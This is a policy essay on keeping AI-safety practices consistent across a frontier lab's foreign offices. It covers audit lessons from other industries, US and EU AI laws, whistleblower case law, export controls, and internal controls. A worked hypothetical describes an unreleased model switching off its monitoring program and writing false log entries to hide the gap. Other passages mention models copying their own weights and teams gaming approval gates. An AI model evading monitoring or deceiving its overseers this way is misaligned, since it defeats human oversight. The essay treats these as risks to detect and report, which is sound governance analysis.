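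The auditors could also have learned more from what the refineries didn't report. Between 2000 and 2002, BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana recorded ten major incidents but no "high potential" incidents, BP's term for events that could easily have become major accidents. Near misses should be far more common than accidents, so a site that records only accidents is probably failing to notice or report its near misses. Auditors of an AI developer could compare each site's near-miss reports with its known failures in the same way.

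BP's home country doesn't seem to have been better protected. The panel linked several of the same deficiencies to lessons BP should have learned from accidents in 2000 at Grangemouth, in Scotland. Distance may have made it easier for managers in London to overlook an American refinery, but BP clearly had trouble with repairs in Britain too.

After Texas City, BP set up an audit group separate from the managers who ran the refineries, and planned to hire about half of its auditors from outside. They would spend ten days at a site instead of a week, check that repairs had been made, and report overdue ones as high as the chief executive. The panel also recommended that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years. These measures address the right problems, but most were still plans in 2007. In 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people.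 This suggests that lessons learned in one division hadn't protected another, but it doesn't show that the refinery reforms failed, because the well belonged to a different part of the company.

### What a lab can do for itself

A lab can copy many of these remedies without government help. It can see what a foreign site does more easily than Danske could, because model work leaves detailed computer records. Headquarters can have training logs and test results copied to it automatically, and auditors can read them before asking the site for anything. Language should also be less of an obstacle, because a lab's own models can translate a site's Malay or Mandarin files in minutes, although auditors should not use the model they are auditing. Headquarters should choose the interpreter for interviews.

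A lab can also carry out surprise inspections much more easily than the FDA can. Auditors in San Francisco can pick one of the Singapore office's models without notice, load a saved copy and rerun the required test without travelling. They still need to visit sometimes, because a log won't show that staff don't take the test seriously.

Most lessons of the Gujarat experiment also apply to a lab. A site manager should have no say in who audits the site or in that person's pay and promotion. Headquarters can choose auditors by lot and have a second team repeat some of their checks. But labs have few people who understand this work, and a London evaluator who audits the Singapore office this year may need a favour from that office next year. BP's auditors were in a similar position, and the panel worried that they all shared the company's view of how to do things. Hiring some auditors from outside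 would help with both problems.

A foreign site shouldn't be able to close its own audit findings. Someone at headquarters should check the evidence of each repair and have the power to suspend the site's permission to train or launch models if a serious repair is late. Checking even a few closed findings can expose false closures. If a site has closed 20 findings and 5 of them aren't fixed, a random sample of 5 has about an 81% chance of including at least one false closure.

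Auditors should return a few months later to check whether the fix has lasted. If the same problem has returned, they should ask why the first fix failed before they accept a second. Suppose the Singapore team keeps skipping the dangerous-capability test because the San Francisco reviewer takes three days to reply. Appointing a reviewer in Singapore's time zone might end the problem, while another reminder will work for only a few weeks.

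### What needs an outsider

None of this works if leaders at headquarters don't want to know about a problem, or know and put off acting on it. A company's auditors can report the problem to them but can't punish them for ignoring it. Danske's head office had confirmed Wilkinson's warning by early 2014, and BP's executives had received reports of slow repairs for years.

Fear of the regulator also helped reduce pollution in Gujarat. Honest audits reduced it mainly at the plants that risked the harshest penalties, so they might have achieved much less if nobody had the power to close a plant. Headquarters can penalize the Singapore site, for example by taking away its computing power, but it can't easily penalize itself, especially if a competitor is about to release a better model and a serious finding would delay the launch.

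A lab can't create a truly common pool of auditors by itself. It can stop its Singapore office from choosing its own auditor, but the lab will still choose and pay any outside firm it hires. Several labs could agree to share a pool, or a government could require one. Outsiders who work inside a lab, as staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR do at Anthropic, may see more than a visiting inspector, but they can't fine the lab or stop a launch.

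A regulator can override a reluctant headquarters and hold every lab to the same standard, but it will still depend on the site for much of what it learns, as the FDA has found. To inspect a lab's Singapore office, an American regulator would need a legal right to enter, visas for its inspectors, and staff who understand how to train a model. Labs pay such people far more than a government does.

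## Which laws follow the work abroad

A frontier lab with offices abroad is usually several companies. The parent might be American, with subsidiaries in Ireland and India that each employ their own staff. Laws bind particular companies and protect particular employees, so it matters which company trained a model and which one employs an engineer. A law that binds the parent can cover a foreign office's work without protecting the people who do it.

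### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The stricter duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

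SB 53 defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", which clearly includes a captive centre. But the law uses affiliates only to add up revenue, so an Indian subsidiary's revenue can help make a lab "large" without making the subsidiary a developer. A subsidiary that fine-tunes its parent's model probably isn't a developer either, unless it uses an enormous amount of computing power itself.

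California law still covers the foreign office's work, because the parent's duties apply to its models. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the framework must address risks from the company's internal use of its models. Suppose the framework promises a dangerous-capability test before every large training run, and the Singapore team skips one. The lab has broken its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The lab might argue that California's laws are presumed not to apply to events outside the state. That defence seems weak for a company that wrote its framework in San Francisco, but it is untested.

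Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model). The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

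The law covers very few of the near misses that headquarters would want to hear about. If a classifier in Singapore let everything through for two days, the failure wouldn't qualify unless it led to severe harm. Large developers must also send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and this duty may be more useful for captive centres.

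New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines developer and affiliate as California's law does, but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a lab could gain time by putting off the decision.

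New York also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A regulator could use those words to treat a lab and its Indian subsidiary as one developer, which would be harder under the California text. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the law as limited to frontier models developed or operated in New York, so it may not cover an unreleased model that the lab built in California and India. The state's Department of Financial Services may be able to clarify this through its broad power to make rules under the Act.

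The state is preparing to enforce the law. Large developers must register by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

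### The EU's AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or trains the model. Its heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk.

Providers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers internal organisation in more detail than either American law. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company and give those people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. One way to meet the first requirement is to appoint a senior executive who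 monitors risk and doesn't also run research or products.

These passages of the chapter don't mention foreign offices, but a lab would struggle to define responsibilities "across all levels" while leaving out the London evaluators. The chapter's definition of an independent external evaluator excludes anyone who depends on the signatory or any of its subsidiaries, so a lab can't present a test by its own foreign office as an outside check.

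Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Another example is not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risk from work done for the signatory, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. That wording could cover an engineer at an Indian subsidiary, but it is only an example in a voluntary code, and an engineer who loses a job can't sue under it.

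The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

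The law is unsettled on how far these rules apply before release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but the Code covers a model's whole life, explicitly including development before release. A lab that plans to sell a model in Europe would be unwise to rely on the exemption, though it has a stronger case for doing so with an experimental model that never leaves the company.

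### Why American whistleblower laws can stop at the border

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer can't punish these employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it, even if mistaken. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate.

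In court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees and give the person who made the report monthly updates. This partly addresses the problem of reports that go unanswered.

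The definition of covered employee doesn't specify where the person works. Courts have repeatedly had to decide whether other American whistleblower laws with the same omission protect employees abroad, and those employees have lost.

Ruben Carnero, an Argentine, worked for the Argentine and Brazilian subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, an American medical equipment maker. He told the parent company that its Latin American subsidiaries were inflating their sales figures, and then lost both jobs. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation* (2006), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, assumed that Carnero was the parent's employee and that his employers had retaliated. He still lost, because American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

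The court found several signs that Congress hadn't meant this part of the Act to apply abroad. Unlike other parts, it didn't expressly apply in foreign countries. Congress had also put the Department of Labor in charge of complaints without giving it power to investigate overseas. The judges accepted that fraud at a foreign subsidiary could hurt American investors just as much as fraud at home, but this didn't change the result. Boston Scientific and its Argentine subsidiary had brought a defamation claim against Carnero in Argentina.

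The Second Circuit reached the same result under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014). Liu lived in Taiwan and was a compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of Siemens, a German company. He reported internally that colleagues were making improper payments to officials in China and North Korea, and said Siemens demoted and then fired him in response. His main link to the United States was Siemens's share listing in New York, which the court considered far too little.

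Liu's case was easy to decide because the parent company was German and none of the events took place in the United States. An engineer in Bengaluru whose manager sits in San Francisco has much stronger American connections, but later employees with strong connections also lost. The D.C. Circuit (2022) ruled against Garvey, an American citizen who worked for a Morgan Stanley subsidiary in Hong Kong. He had raised concerns with superiors in New York and claimed that people in the United States had organised the retaliation. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds that Whistleblower Provision Does Not Apply Extraterritorially* agreed that the court had applied the law carefully, but said the decision revealed a gap in protection at American multinationals.

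The case closest to a frontier lab's situation is *Daramola v. Oracle America* (available on FindLaw), decided in 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Tayo Daramola worked from Montreal for the Canadian subsidiary of the software company Oracle. He managed projects for colleges in Texas, Utah and Washington, had American supervisors, and used Oracle's servers in California. He believed Oracle was selling colleges a product it couldn't deliver, and reported this to Oracle America and the American securities regulator. He said Oracle then took him off the project and lowered his performance rating, and he resigned.

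Daramola lost under both federal laws. The court gave most weight to his Canadian employer, contract and home, and said using an American server couldn't turn foreign work into domestic work. He also lost under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protections are in the same code, so this part of the decision is the most worrying for a lab's staff abroad.

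SB 53 could arguably be read more broadly. California courts can infer from a law's purpose that it applies outside the state, and there is less reason to confine a law against catastrophes to one territory than a law about wages. An executive in San Francisco who orders a dismissal in India has also arguably broken the law in California. But Daramola's supervisors were in the United States, and that didn't help him. The Ninth Circuit did not rule out cases in which the employee abroad and the American parent are "so intertwined" that American law applies. An engineer whom the parent employs under a California contract and sends to London for a year would have a better chance of being covered than someone the British subsidiary hired.

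MultiState notes that the final version of the RAISE Act leaves out whistleblower protection, so staff in New York also have to rely on other laws.

### The European approach to staff abroad

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 places duties on the local employer. A company in the EU with at least 50 workers must have its own internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the person who made it what the company is doing about it. Workers can also go straight to a public authority. If the company later dismisses or demotes someone who reported, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

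Article 87 of the AI Act extends these protections to reports that a company has broken the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought existing whistleblower protection was too limited and recommended that the EU's AI Office open its own channel for AI disclosures. The office did so in November 2025.

In 2021 the European Commission told multinationals that a central reporting channel at headquarters couldn't replace local ones. In its view, every subsidiary with 50 or more workers needs its own channel. A subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers may use the parent's staff to investigate reports, under certain conditions, but a larger one must be able to handle them itself. OpenAI's Dublin office, with just over 120 employees, could therefore share investigators with headquarters today but would lose that option if it grew as planned. Denmark and Germany have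 still let groups rely on central channels, so a lab can't assume that the same rule applies across the EU.

The practical argument for the Commission's view is that a worker can use a local channel in the local language and under local law. But the people who understand an AI model may be in San Francisco, in which case a report that stays in Dublin won't get the model fixed. Staff may still choose the group's channel, so a lab can offer both.

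London is outside the EU. British law has protected whistleblowers since 1998, and covers disclosures about failures that happened in another country.

### Staff who aren't allowed to see the failure

A foreign evaluator can't help with an incident if the law forbids headquarters from sharing the details. American export rules treat a lab's own overseas subsidiary as a foreign destination, so sending controlled technology from San Francisco to Bengaluru is an export even if it stays on the company's network. Showing it to an Indian citizen in the San Francisco office can also count as an export to India, known as a "deemed export".

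These rules' coverage of AI technology has changed quickly. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. The June 2026 order then cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two models for 18 days. A lab that relies on staff in London for evaluation needs to know who would do that work if a similar order came in the week before a launch.

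Export rules can restrict the details of an incident even when they don't restrict the model. If a model gives usable instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, the transcript may contain controlled technology. Headquarters might then need a licence to send it to reviewers in Singapore, or might remove the instructions and ask the reviewers to judge the answer without them.

Security duties have a similar effect. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by their own staff. Keeping the weights in one country is an obvious way to protect them. Evaluators elsewhere could still send the model questions, but might not be able to look inside it to find out why it failed.

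On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

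If the final list covers ByteDance Seed's models, the company's Singapore safety team could presumably keep testing them with attacks through an interface. But training the models to behave more safely generally requires a copy of the weights, or at least control over them, so this training might need the Chinese government's permission. It is too early to say whether the rules will be less strict for transfers within one company.

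### An engineer in Bengaluru

Suppose an engineer at the Bengaluru subsidiary of a San Francisco lab maintains a system in which an unreleased model practises coding tasks. At 5 p.m. on Friday 8 January 2027, the engineer sees from the logs that the model switched off the program monitoring it and wrote false entries to hide the gap. The model did this without a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt, and the model's weights are still where they should be.

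India adds a deadline of its own. Directions that its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, issued in April 2022 give companies six hours to report certain cyber incidents, including suspicious activity that affects AI systems. The table assumes that every clock starts when the engineer sees the logs:

| Who must report | To whom | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian subsidiary | CERT-In | Friday, 11 p.m. in Bengaluru (6 hours) | The tampering counts as a cyber incident |
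| American parent | Police or another suitable authority | Saturday, 5 p.m. in Bengaluru (24 hours) | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| American parent | New York's Department of Financial Services | Monday, 3.30 a.m. in San Francisco (72 hours) | Materially higher catastrophic risk, and the model is within New York's scope |
| American parent | California's Office of Emergency Services | Saturday 23 January (15 days) | Materially higher catastrophic risk |
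| Provider of the model in the EU | EU AI Office | Wednesday 13 January (5 days) | A serious cybersecurity breach, and the EU rules apply before release |

The 24-hour and EU reporting duties probably don't apply to these facts, though the EU duty might if the model had copied its weights elsewhere. California's 15-day duty probably does apply. None of these laws requires the engineer personally to report anything, so the companies' duties depend on the engineer telling someone.

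The New York deadline would be tight even for a well-run lab. The engineer finds the problem at 3.30 a.m. on Friday, San Francisco time, which leaves headquarters one working day and a weekend. If the engineer waits until Monday morning to mention it, the deadline will pass before most people in San Francisco are awake.

The lab could argue that the reporting period starts later, because SB 53 measures it from when the developer discovers the incident, and the engineer works for a different company. If the site's manager waits a week to tell the parent, it is unsettled whether the parent has "discovered" anything during that week. The court in Carnero's case thought it quite possible that the foreign subsidiaries were the parent's agents, and what an agent learns at work often counts as known to the company it acts for. It is safer to count from the moment anyone at the site knew.

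If the model had instead hidden its tampering during a test meant to see whether it would, neither California nor New York would require a report, however worrying the result. A team that runs many such tests could easily disagree with headquarters about whether a particular one was "designed to elicit this behavior".

The engineer's position is worse than the lab's. SB 53 probably doesn't protect the engineer, because the employer and contract are Indian. Even an engineer in San Francisco who maintains a training system might not be "responsible for" the risk of critical incidents, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU Directive is unlikely to help a person who works in India for an Indian company, though the lab might choose not to retaliate because breaking its promises under the Code would be embarrassing.

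Indian law offers little whistleblower protection in its place. Parliament passed a whistleblower act in 2014, but it covers only wrongdoing by public servants, and the government never brought it into force. Company law requires listed companies and some others to have a complaints channel and to protect those who use it. A private subsidiary of a foreign lab often falls outside that rule, so the engineer has only ordinary employment law and whatever the lab promises in its own policy.

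An AI lab's engineer in Bengaluru can write to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must accept reports from any member of the public. A colleague in San Francisco fired for doing the same would have a plausible case against the lab, but the engineer in Bengaluru would probably have one only if the lab had written equivalent protection into the Indian contract.

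## Measures that kept practices intact

An engineer in Bengaluru who gets no help from Californian law depends mostly on the lab's own measures. Companies in other industries have found ways to keep practices consistent across countries, and researchers have measured the effects of a few of them. Nobody has published such a measurement for an AI lab, so most of the evidence below comes from other industries.

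### A fixed core with room around it

A lab that lets every site adjust its safety tests can end up with several different tests, but if it forbids all adjustment, the tests may not work in a language such as Malay. Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan studied how an aerospace multinational handled this tension when it spread a quality-management practice called ACE (Achieving Competitive Excellence) to its subsidiaries. The company expected the practice to vary and decided in advance where to allow variation.

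Sites earned certificates at rising levels of achievement, from qualifying to bronze, silver and gold. A site could start with the basics and take on harder parts later, and headquarters could see roughly how far each site had got. The company also specified which parts of the practice every site had to carry out as written and which parts a site could change. It treated a poor fit at a single site as a reason to adjust the practice there, and one that kept recurring across sites as a reason to change the practice itself.

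In the imaginary lab, the mandatory part of the dangerous-capability test would include all 300 questions, a fair sample of the planned data, and approval before the run. The Singapore office could add translations and choose who marks the answers, but couldn't drop the 40 questions that take longest to mark. If the offices in Singapore, London and Zurich all complained about waiting overnight for a reviewer, headquarters would treat the wait as a fault in the rule and appoint reviewers in other time zones.

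Certified levels need more care in a lab than in a factory, because a beginner site that trains models can do as much damage as an expert one. A site's level should therefore determine what work it may do. For example, a new office might fine-tune small models for six months and get permission for large training runs only after outside assessors had watched it handle a bad test result.

The case study of ACE at one company shows that a multinational can run such a system, but not how much the system improved the sites' work. In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel came closer to measuring the effect of a certified practice when they examined nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. Their results offer modest support at best. Adopters were afterwards more likely to report no injuries that qualified for workers' compensation, but the researchers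 found no change in the total cost of injuries.

Running the system takes assessors and a group at headquarters that answers requests for changes. If the group takes three months to reply, sites will make the changes anyway. A more basic danger is that headquarters may put the wrong things in the core. Someone has to know which parts make a practice work, because the 40 slow questions look like something a sensible manager would make optional.

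### Intel's opposite rule

Intel avoided that problem by making nearly everything mandatory. Under its "Copy Exactly!" method, engineers develop a chip-making process at one factory, and other factories reproduce it down to details that nobody has shown to matter, such as the make of a pump or the length of a pipe. Those factories may depart from the original only if copying is physically impossible or a change brings an overwhelming benefit.

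Engineers first match what goes into each machine, such as the pressure and purity of a gas, then compare what the machines do to the silicon, and finally compare the electrical behaviour of the finished chips and the share that work. If two factories differ at any stage, the engineers look for the cause and remove it rather than adjusting another setting to compensate, which would only hide the difference. Once a factory is running, an engineer who wants to improve the process has to convince a committee drawn from several sites, and all the sites then adopt any approved change.

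Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, described the results in the company's technical journal in 1998. New factories had once taken a long time to produce as high a share of working chips as the factory they were copying, but with later generations of chips they matched it from the start. This is Intel's account of its own success, and the company was improving in other ways during the same years. But the share of working chips is an objective measure, and the comparison is between Intel's own factories before and after the change.

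Copying also worked well for a franchise company that Gabriel Szulanski and Robert Jensen (2006) followed as it expanded into other countries. Growth stalled where local operators adapted the business at the outset, assuming their country was different, but was remarkably fast where they stuck closely to the original. The study measured growth, not safety, but its practical advice to get the original working before changing it would suit a lab.

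Exact copying slows local improvements. In 2004 Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu modelled the trade-off mathematically and found that a company may do best to freeze a process for a while, because each change sets back its learning of how to run the process well. How long the freeze should last depends on how much the company already knows and how hard the process is to learn. Safety testing for AI changes so often that a long freeze would leave every site with an obsolete test. Copying also spreads mistakes. Union Carbide's plants at Bhopal and Institute had the same design, so they had at least some of the same dangers.

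A lab can copy some things far more easily than Intel could. The test program, the questions and the saved model are files, so the Singapore office can immediately run exactly the same ones as San Francisco. It can't copy an evaluator's sense that an answer looks odd. A lab would probably do best to combine Intel's rule for whatever the computers run with the aerospace company's rule for additions. Singapore would then always run the English questions unchanged, followed by its own Malay ones.

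### Approval that the computers check

A written rule depends on people remembering it. If the lab builds the rule into the system that allocates computing power, the system will block the training run and show an error message when a team forgets.

Suppose the Singapore team asks the system for 2,000 chips. The system checks for an approval that names this model, this data and this purpose. It identifies each file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so changing a single word of the data changes the hash and the approval no longer applies. If everything matches, the run starts. The same check can control access to a model's weights or its release to customers. This deals with the London team's problem of testing a model on Friday and finding that colleagues had altered it by Monday.

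Google has long used a check of this kind for ordinary software. Its system, Binary Authorization for Borg, can block a program from running in the company's data centres unless the code meets set requirements, such as review by a second engineer. Staff can override it in an emergency, but the override leaves a record. Anthropic said in 2025 that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. Both controls mainly protect against tampering and theft. The public information about them comes from the companies and doesn't include figures on how much tampering or theft they prevented.

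Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of drug-ordering software with 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia. When a clinician in one group ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that dangerously strengthens it, the software came close to blocking the order outright. In 57% of these cases the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the other group, which relied on the hospitals' existing safeguards.

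That is a very large effect for a software change. But even a nearly hard stop failed in more than two cases in five, and the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A lab would face the same trade-off, since a gate that blocks a site from tightening the Malay filter when it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco is a hazard. The lab can avoid most of this problem by letting any site withdraw a model or strengthen a safeguard immediately, and requiring approval only for changes in the other direction.

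There are several ways around a software gate. A team can stay under a threshold by splitting one large run into four small ones, unless the system adds up related runs. The gate doesn't cover a copy of the weights on rented computers, so the lab has to secure the weights as well. If two administrators who share an office in San Francisco can switch the gate off, control is weakest at headquarters, and it would be safer to require one administrator there and another in London.

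More important, the computer can verify that a reviewer approved the run, but not that the reviewer read the evidence or that the evidence was reported honestly. The team that keeps drawing samples until one scores low would pass this check every time. Headquarters can make such behaviour more visible by having the system run the test itself and record every attempt. It can also look for reviewers who approve 300-page reports in 40 seconds. Neither measure helps much when a worried reviewer reads the evidence carefully but approves the run anyway because the chief executive wants it.

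A good software gate will probably prevent nearly all skipped reviews, leaving errors of judgement made during reviews as the main failures. A lab that counted only skipped reviews would then wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

### Staff who move and managers who sit elsewhere

Judgement passes between sites mainly through people who move. Microsoft sent experienced staff from Redmond to Hyderabad before and during the work on Windows Vista, but it wasn't possible to tell from that project whether the moves made a difference. Prithwiraj Choudhury (2016) found a better test at the Indian research centre of a large American technology company, using records on 1,315 employees. Some managers there had returned to India after working abroad. The company assigned graduates to managers by rigid rules that ignored the graduates' own qualities, so the assignment was close to random.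 Graduates assigned to a returnee manager later filed more American patents, and there was some evidence that the returnees served as a link to headquarters.

This is unusually close to a frontier lab's situation because it concerns researchers at a captive centre. But patents differ from safety reports, and a manager who helps graduates get noticed in America won't necessarily help them deliver bad news there.

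Sending people abroad doesn't reliably help either. Ingmar Björkman, Wilhelm Barner-Rasmussen and Li Li (2004) studied 134 subsidiaries in Finland and China and found no evidence that expatriate managers increased the transfer of knowledge to other parts of the company, though activities that built shared values and personal contacts across the company did. Chang, Gong and Peng (2012) studied 162 British subsidiaries of Taiwanese companies and found that expatriates raised a subsidiary's performance when they were able and motivated to pass on what they knew. A lab should therefore choose liaison staff who teach and listen well, even over a brilliant evaluator who hates explaining things.

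In an exchange, a Singapore evaluator might spend three months on the San Francisco review team, deciding on other sites' requests, while someone from San Francisco takes the Singapore job and has to wait overnight for approvals. Afterwards, each knows whom to call at the other site. The main drawbacks are moving expenses, slower work during the handover and, for some staff, the need for visas. When exchanges fail, it is usually because the connection between the sites came to depend on one person, who then left.

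If the safety lead in Singapore reports to the head of the Singapore office, the manager who promised a customer a launch date also sets the safety lead's pay. Under a separate reporting line, a safety executive in San Francisco hires and pays the safety lead. The head of the Singapore office can complain about the lead but can't overrule or dismiss them.

Danske Bank illustrates the lack of a separate reporting line. An investigation it commissioned found that the people responsible for controls at its Estonian branch weren't independent enough of the branch. Evidence that a separate line improves results is harder to find, but Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher (or less negative) stock returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The reporting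 line may have made the difference, or careful boards may have both insisted on such a line and avoided bad loans.

Safety staff also need to receive their funding through their separate reporting line. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 criticised NASA because its safety staff depended for funding on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. In a lab, computing power matters as much as salaries. An evaluator in Singapore who must ask the training team for chips to test that team's model isn't independent, even if the organisation chart shows a separate line. A separate line may also not protect evaluators if the safety executive in San Francisco is under pressure to launch, because the executive will pass that pressure on to them.

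The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk has combined travelling staff with a separate reporting line. Since the 1990s it has employed a small team of "facilitators", experienced professionals who travel in pairs and aim to visit every unit of the company about every three years. They interview managers and ordinary staff to check whether the unit follows the company's written principles, agree with the unit on what it will change and by when, and follow up on whether it did. They also help units learn from each other, which an auditor normally wouldn't do.

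A facilitator can find problems that an audit of records misses, because staff may tell someone who will help fix a test why they think it is pointless. The visits take little staff time. If a lab with six foreign sites sent two people to each site twice a year, and each visit took them two weeks including preparation and writing up, the total would be 48 person-weeks a year, about one full-time job.

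Most of the evidence for the facilitators comes from Novo Nordisk and from researchers who described its methods with its help. The company used to publish the share of agreed actions that units had completed, which measures follow-up, not quality. In December 2012, after more than a decade of facilitation, the FDA sent the company a warning letter about a filling plant in Bagsværd, the Copenhagen suburb where it has its headquarters. One warning letter doesn't mean the method failed, but it shows that friendly visits can't replace inspection, even near headquarters. A three-year cycle would also be far too slow for an AI site, which might train several generations of models between visits.

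### Outsiders with a desk inside

Under all of these methods, headquarters still judges itself. Independently paid auditors and surprise inspections can reduce that problem, and in 2026 two labs went further by letting outsiders work inside their companies for weeks or months.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI developers. Outside testers used to receive the finished model shortly before release, too late to catch problems that arise much earlier in development, such as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of scheming, adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Those procedures and norms may weaken when work moves abroad.

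Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement to examiners who work inside a bank. The six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove confidential details.

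METR's main report so far was on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. That is a little over half a year of one person's time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Staffing this work would be a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size, but it is a large one for METR, which has to find and pay the people.

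The access showed METR a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk assessments that outside testing could not have revealed. Anthropic's public risk report, released in August, put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic was less certain and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models at issue was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a lab with offices abroad, the most useful thing an embedded outsider can do is compare what people inside believe with what the lab officially reports.

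METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to share the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Lawmakers therefore couldn't see the evidence, even though Anthropic has a large safety team in their country, and the company's most senior person there could only pass on the refusal.

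OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will begin by examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found it a lot like contract work.

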